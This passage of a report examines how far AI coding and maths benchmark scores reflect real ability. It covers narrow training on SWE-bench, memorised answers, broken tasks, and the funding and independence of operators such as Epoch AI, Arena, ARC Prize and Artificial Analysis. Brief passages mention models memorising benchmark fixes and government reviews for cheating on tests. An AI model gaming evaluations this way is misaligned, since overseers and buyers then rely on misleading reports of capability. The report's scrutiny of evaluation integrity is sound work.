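| Writing missing code | 6 | 1 |
| Completing code | 1 | 6 |
| Repairing code | 1 | 6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 | 5 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the models gained between 13 and 33 points. On the four other tests, 18 of the 28 results were worse than before. One model, OpenHands LM 32B, rose from 7% to 37% on SWE-bench but fell from 47% to 14% on code repair.

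Four of the 18 falls came from one small model that often failed to follow the instructions after its extra training. Without that model, there are 14 falls and ten rises, and many of the changes are too small to distinguish from chance. The six improvements in writing missing code are also small, between 0.3 and 4.7 points, but they suggest that a little of the training may have carried over.

The new tests allowed the models no tools and only one reply, while the extra training had taught them to work as agents that search files and run commands. A fairer test of general skill would also include other jobs for agents, such as adding a feature or updating old code. The study is good evidence that a 30-point gain on SWE-bench can come with no gain on a different kind of programming task, but weaker evidence that the training was useless to people who want an agent to fix bugs.

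It also covers models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, whose developers had much less varied training data than the leading companies do. Shibaev and colleagues accept that large differences in benchmark scores usually reflect real differences in ability, and that the leading models have clearly improved at many kinds of coding. They object to relying on one benchmark to choose between models with similar scores, a choice buyers often have to make.

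### Scores and time saved

Few studies have directly compared benchmark rank with programmers' productivity. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The leading models at the time could solve 40–52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified by themselves.

A simple example shows how both could be true. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to fix a bug, and 20 minutes to review a model's patch. If the patch is bad, the programmer starts again. The average time with the model is

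20 + (1 − p) × 60,

where p is the chance that the patch is acceptable. If the programmer takes a benchmark score of 60% as the value of p, the expected time is 44 minutes, a saving of 16. If only 30% of the patches are really acceptable, the average is 62 minutes, and the model wastes time. In practice a programmer can often repair a bad patch instead of discarding it, so the loss would usually be smaller.

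METR says the difference between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising, but it doesn't claim to have found the cause. The trial also measured how people worked with the tools of early 2025, which were far less capable than today's.

More recent reports from users are favourable but harder to rely on. An engineer at the software company Vercel told Anthropic that Fable 5.2 had taken days to finish projects that had occupied a team for weeks with other models. Anthropic selected this account for its launch. Franzen suggests that engineering teams measure for themselves how long a change takes to get through review and how often someone has to redirect the agent.

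Few teams could use such measurements to separate closely ranked models. A company would need to randomly assign about 1,500 comparable jobs to each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the patch acceptance rate from 40% to 45%. A benchmark is much cheaper, which helps explain why companies use scores they know are imperfect. A smaller trial would be enough to find out whether a model saves any time at all, which probably matters more to a company.

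The model with the highest score isn't always the best choice either. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most coding, although Fable 5.2 scores higher on FrontierCode. Opus costs half as much per token, but at its maximum reasoning setting it cost $12.82 per FrontierCode task, while Fable got nearly the same score for $6.72 at a lower setting. At its maximum setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the previous setting.

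### How far the evidence can separate the causes

Scores and real ability have risen together. In METR's study, newer models produced more patches that passed the tests and more that maintainers accepted. The acceptance rate appeared to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score, but that difference wasn't statistically significant and mostly disappeared when METR counted only the models that had been the best when released.

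Developers also improved things that SWE-bench doesn't measure. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the progress METR found was in code quality. Anthropic presumably had reasons besides the benchmark to work on this, such as customer complaints. Tuning for a better test, such as FrontierCode, could help customers in the same way.

Each kind of comparison can rule out some explanations for a high score:

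| Comparison | What it can separate | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The same tasks with and without access to the answers | Solving a bug and looking up its fix | Whether the model remembers the fix from training |
| Old tasks and new ones | Memory and skill | Whether the new tasks are equally hard |
| Tests and maintainers' reviews | Passing and being acceptable | How much time an acceptable patch saves |
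| The same model before and after extra training | The effect of that training and other improvements | Whether a leading company's training has the same effect |

The effect of memorisation on scores is especially hard to measure. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, in which models tested on two older coding benchmarks did much better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones. Some of the more familiar problems may also have been easier. The harness affects scores too. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* measured 38.3% and 50.7% for the same small OpenAI model in two harnesses.

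Companies almost never publish what their leading commercial models would have scored without benchmark-related training, so outsiders can't calculate how much of a rise from 23% to 80% came from better programming ability.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra proposes that every published coding leaderboard should have an audit trail, a record of how far its tasks can be trusted. It would cover how people reviewed the tasks, which ones they removed, any details that the tests require but the tasks don't mention, the checks for leaked answers, and what remains uncertain. If some tasks are more reliable than others, the leaderboard would also give a separate score for the more reliable ones. Companies that publish scores on internal benchmarks would have to meet the same standard.

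The second score could change a buyer's choice. Suppose 500 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are sound and 231 are broken:

| Model | Sound tasks passed | Broken tasks passed | Score on all tasks | Score on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 420 | 100 | 71% | 84% |
| B | 400 | 150 | 75% | 80% |

Model B leads the official ranking, but model A solves more of the tasks that measure something useful. Calculating a score on only those tasks takes very little work once the operator knows which tasks are broken. OpenAI published the totals from its two audits but, as Ganhotra notes, not its verdict on each task, so other people can't calculate this score from OpenAI's results.

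Finding broken tasks is expensive. OpenAI's engineers made at least 1,430 separate reviews of SWE-bench Pro tasks, five for each of the 286. If a review takes an hour and an engineer costs $100 an hour, that comes to $143,000, excluding the cost of the agents and of settling disagreements. Writing better tasks from the start costs even more. At 40 hours each, 100 FrontierCode tasks would take 4,000 hours, or $400,000 at the same rate. AI agents can do some of the checking more cheaply, but in OpenAI's audit they led to fewer tasks being marked as broken than the engineers' reviews did.

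An operator would also have to repeat the leak checks as new models come out, because a task that was new to one model may be in the next one's training data. An honest audit can also put an operator out of business. OpenAI stopped supporting two benchmarks because of its findings, and an operator that skips the audit may keep its users for longer.

Publishing details of faulty tasks could help submitters tune their models. This risk is small when the tests are public, since anyone can already read them, but on a hidden benchmark a list of every unstated requirement would give away part of the answers. The operator of a hidden benchmark could instead correct the tasks and publish only the number and kinds of faults.

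AI companies already disclose some problems in footnotes. OpenAI marked its SWE-bench Pro score for GPT-5.5 with a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization", and Anthropic reported that its checks had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. An audit trail would let readers see how much such problems matter, but it wouldn't show that maintainers reject many passing patches, because even a fair test may not measure code quality. An operator could measure this by asking maintainers to review a random sample of passing patches from each leading model. With 50 patches per model, the acceptance rate would have a margin of error of about 14 points, which is too large to rank close competitors but small enough to detect a gap like the one METR found.

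## Who runs and pays for benchmarks

Benchmark operators need money to write tasks, check them and run every model several times, and they get much of it from the companies they rank. They also rely on developers for early access to models, which lets them publish scores on launch day, when interest is highest, and for citations, without which they soon lose their audience. An operator may therefore hesitate to offend even a developer that pays it nothing.

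| Operator | What it receives from AI companies | What they might hope to influence |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (FrontierMath) | Payment for writing the problems | Who sees the questions and answers |
| Arena | Fees for private evaluations | How many versions a customer can test, and how the site treats its public models |
| ARC Prize | Donations and free use of models | Which models it tests, and when it publishes |
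| Artificial Analysis | Fees for private benchmarking | Which tests count, and how much |

None of these payments is evidence of bias by itself. The rules that limit the payer matter more, as does whether outsiders can tell if the operator follows them.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

FrontierMath consists of several hundred original maths problems. A typical one takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. The sponsorship became public in December, just before OpenAI announced a record score for its model o3.

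Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed the terms a month later. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the questions and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it requested before the November announcement but received only in December.

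Many of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems had not known that OpenAI was funding the benchmark. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a complaint by one of the contractors, they had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to discuss problems by email, so most assumed that no AI company would see the answers. Epoch AI admitted that its contract had allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI also said the company should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership.

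OpenAI had the answers, so it could have trained on them or used the problems to choose between versions of a model. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. Nobody has produced evidence to the contrary, but outsiders can't inspect a verbal agreement or OpenAI's training data.

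The 50 problems with withheld solutions allow a partial check. If OpenAI had trained on the other solutions, its models should do unusually well on those problems compared with the 50, while rivals' models should not. But for a model that solves a quarter of the problems, the difference between its scores on 250 problems and on 50 has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gap would have to reach about 13 points to stand out from chance. The check could detect a memorised answer key but would probably miss a small advantage.

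OpenAI's high scores are weak evidence of misuse. For both o3 and o3-mini, it announced one score of 10% or less and another of at least 25%. In a comment under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI said it got 11% when it tested o3-mini itself and didn't know what explained OpenAI's higher score. It had no part in OpenAI's runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a better harness or more compute, or that the scores differ because OpenAI tested on 180 problems and Epoch AI on 290.

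Epoch AI has also published an embarrassing result for a company that paid it. In July 2025 xAI paid for an evaluation of its model Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, with no confidentiality agreement. Grok 4 solved one of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier, or 2%. If anything, the rush to publish lowered Grok 4's score. Network errors and timeouts interrupted eight of the problems, and Epoch AI sent those straight to grading, which usually meant a wrong answer. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%.

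### Errors in 42% of the problems

On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a revised FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the details:

| | Main set | Hardest tier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Remaining | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Models' scores rose after the FrontierMath audit, but their ranking stayed broadly the same, according to Epoch AI's posts in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors therefore seem to have lowered most models' scores by similar amounts, which counts against the idea that the errors favoured OpenAI.

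Epoch AI made an earlier correction after finding in January 2026 that its grading program had rejected correct answers to one of the hardest problems. This could have looked suspicious because all five entries that gained were OpenAI models, but they had answered correctly and their original scores were unfair. Almost all the problems are secret, so readers have to take the operator's word for such changes.

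Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about funding and access before they take part, and its FrontierMath pages now carry a notice about OpenAI. Disclosure lets readers judge a score more cautiously, but a sponsor that has the answers still has them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a newer benchmark that avoids this by using problems mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so there are no answers to share. The problems were chosen so that a computer can check any proposed solution. A sponsor could practise on them, but a correct solution would still be a new mathematical result.

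### Arena's customers

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and became a company in April 2025. In January 2026 the company, then called LMArena, announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion (LMArena, 2026). The university's investment arm was one of the two lead investors.

Arena's website is free to use, and its income comes from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells analysis of visitors' votes to AI developers and other businesses. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026) reports that its annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December to $100 million in June. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said it competes "for the same dollar" as companies that help developers refine their models with human feedback. Developers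 are therefore paying partly for help in pleasing the kind of people whose votes decide the public ranking.

According to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, Arena counts only votes from visitors who don't know which models they are comparing. This prevents voters from favouring a customer's model by name, but it doesn't control how often the site shows each model. Arena also has a strong commercial reason not to sell leaderboard places. It argues in TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) that accepting even a nine-figure payment for first place would destroy the value of the whole business.

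That argument is convincing about selling first place outright, which rivals would probably notice and which would drive away other customers, but less so about advantages that are harder to see, such as extra tests or faster help. According to Sacra, Arena charges customers by the number of contests, votes and prompts they use, so it earns more when a developer tests more. If the paid service covers unreleased models, the cap of three private versions proposed by Singh and colleagues would also limit sales.

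Revenue from its paid service could make it harder for Arena to give up private testing. It can't explain why Arena first allowed the practice, because Meta tested its 27 versions months before the service existed. Outsiders can recalculate ratings from the votes that Arena releases, but those votes don't show which developers are customers or how many versions each has tested. Arena could publish both without revealing the results of any private test.

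Midha (2025), writing for one of Arena's investors, argued in *Investing in LMArena* that no business would rely on AI systems "evaluated by their own creators". Arena excludes the creators from the voting, but they now provide much of its income.

### Donations to ARC Prize

The ARC Prize Foundation is a non-profit that takes donations from individuals, foundations and AI companies. It also accepts free computing and free use of companies' models, which can be valuable when a single run costs as much as GPT-6 Astra's did. Its testing policy denies sponsors access to hidden tasks, influence over its methods and any say in when it publishes. The foundation lists all its donors publicly.

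A separate rule on personal interests requires board members and staff to disclose any shares they hold in a company whose models the foundation tests, and any advisory roles or past or pending jobs there. They must stay out of decisions about testing that company's models or publishing the results. For example, an employee who had accepted a job at Google could not help decide whether to publish a score for Gemini. The policy doesn't require the foundation to make these disclosures public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has stepped aside.

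The recusal rule can't guard against the foundation's own interest in keeping a donor, because everyone there shares it. That job falls to fixed procedures, such as the 30-day deadline for publishing. They protect against favouritism only where the foundation follows them without exception, and it still has a lot of discretion. It chooses which models to test, and it published Astra runs that cost up to five times its own limit.

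The public donor list at least lets readers check whether a company that benefits from such an exception has also given money. A donation would be a reason to ask for an explanation, but it would not prove that the company received anything in return.

The three academics who review the foundation's policy come from New York University, the Santa Fe Institute and Columbia University. The board may also consult them about which outside entries to verify and how to respond to rule-breaking, but the board makes those decisions. The replays that ARC Prize publishes for ARC-AGI-3 are a better check on individual results, because they show every move a model made and anyone can look for mistakes in them without having to trust the academics or the staff.

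### How Artificial Analysis chooses its tests

Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron started Artificial Analysis as a side project in 2023, at first spending only hundreds of dollars of their own money on testing. By January 2026 it had just over 20 staff. The founders said in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026) that the company sells research subscriptions to businesses and private benchmarking to companies that build AI. The investors named on its website include Shawn Wang, who conducted that interview, and Nat Friedman, who paid for the pilot of FrontierMath.

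Artificial Analysis' independence policy, in *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, forbids model providers from paying for results, changes of method or a listing. The company also has a rule against giving evaluators a better model than customers get, which a developer could do through a private connection. To check for this, Artificial Analysis opens accounts that developers can't trace to it and repeats the tests as an ordinary customer. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that no developer has objected, because each wants to be sure that its competitors can't cheat either. Outsiders can't check how often the company runs these tests or what it finds.

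The choice of tests gives Artificial Analysis more influence than any single result does. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of other benchmarks, and the version history published by Artificial Analysis shows how fast it changes. Of the ten tests in the January 2026 index, not one remained in the same version by November. In October the company also gave its four categories equal weight. Until then agents and general tasks had counted for 30% each, and coding and science for 20% each. Even if the tests themselves had stayed the same, new weights like these could have reversed a ranking:

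| Model | Agents and general tasks | Coding and science | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| B | 50 | 54 | 51.6 | 52.0 |

Artificial Analysis usually gives reasons when it changes its tests. In June it dropped a test of following instructions because the test no longer separated the leading models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September it dropped a science test for the same reason and added more private tests to make tuning harder (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These reasons are sensible, and frequent changes give developers less time to tune for any one test. But a company with many defensible options could still choose the one that suits a customer, and readers could not tell from the announcement alone.

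Artificial Analysis publishes each test's score and weight, so anyone who disagrees with the weights can recalculate its index with different ones. It also publishes its prompts, so outsiders can rerun the public tests, but they can't fully repeat the tests with private tasks or answers. Those tests made up 45% of the index after a September update, up from 40%, according to a company post archived by The Code.

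Some tests come from companies with products to sell. Cognition's FrontierCode counts for 15% of the index, and tests by Zapier and Surge AI count for 5% each. Surge also sells human feedback to AI developers, so it could gain if a prominent test increased demand for that feedback. There is no sign that any of these companies paid for a place. But the published independence rule mentions only providers, and extending it to companies that supply tests would be easy.

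### Developers that test themselves

A developer that writes a test, runs it and grades the answers controls every choice that affects its score. Hill-Smith described an early example to Latent Space: Google's claim that Gemini 1.0 Ultra beat GPT-4 on the multiple-choice test MMLU. According to Google's technical report, Google got the winning score by having Gemini reason through each question 32 times and taking the most common answer if enough attempts agreed. With the standard prompt, Gemini scored lower than GPT-4. Artificial Analysis began running its own tests partly because developers prompted their models so differently.

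Developers have even more freedom in grading when answers need judgement. xAI graded Grok 4's answers to the USAMO, a proof-based American maths olympiad, but explained little about how it did so. Epoch AI says in *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* that this practice is common and makes comparison difficult. A generous grader might accept a proof with a gap that a competition judge would penalise, and a reader who sees only the total score can't tell whether this happened.

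Developers' own tests can still be valuable. A company that sells a coding agent sees thousands of real failures and can turn them into tasks that an academic group would never think of. The scores become much more trustworthy when someone else runs the test and rivals can win it. OpenAI created GDPval, a set of office tasks from 44 occupations, and Artificial Analysis built its own version with its own harness and judges. In June 2026 this was the most heavily weighted test in the index, at 20%. Artificial Analysis reported these ratings, on a scale that sets human experts at 1,000:

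| Model | Developer | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1,818 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1,638 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 1,531 |

OpenAI's best model trailed on tasks that OpenAI had written. This shows that a company can lose on its own test when others run it, though OpenAI may still have had a small advantage. FrontierCode divides the work in a similar way. Outside programmers wrote the tasks and Artificial Analysis runs the models, but Cognition reviews every task itself.

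### What governments can add

Government evaluators don't need income from the companies they test or prominent news coverage on launch day, so they can more easily publish findings that don't help anyone's sales. For example, when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed its past tests for cheating, it published faults in its own tasks.

Without a law that requires access, government evaluators depend on developers' cooperation, just as private operators do. They mostly study security and safety, so a business can't use their results to find out which model writes the best code. They may have to withhold some findings because attackers could use them. Governments also have their own interests, such as how domestic companies compare with foreign ones, and a public leaderboard would give officials a reason to care who comes first.

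A government body might therefore be more useful auditing private benchmarks than running another one. It could inspect a sample of hidden tasks, confirm who has received the answers, and compare the list of paying customers with the exceptions the operator has made. An auditor who could see FrontierMath's problems and consult a few mathematicians might have found many of the 147 faulty problems before June 2026.
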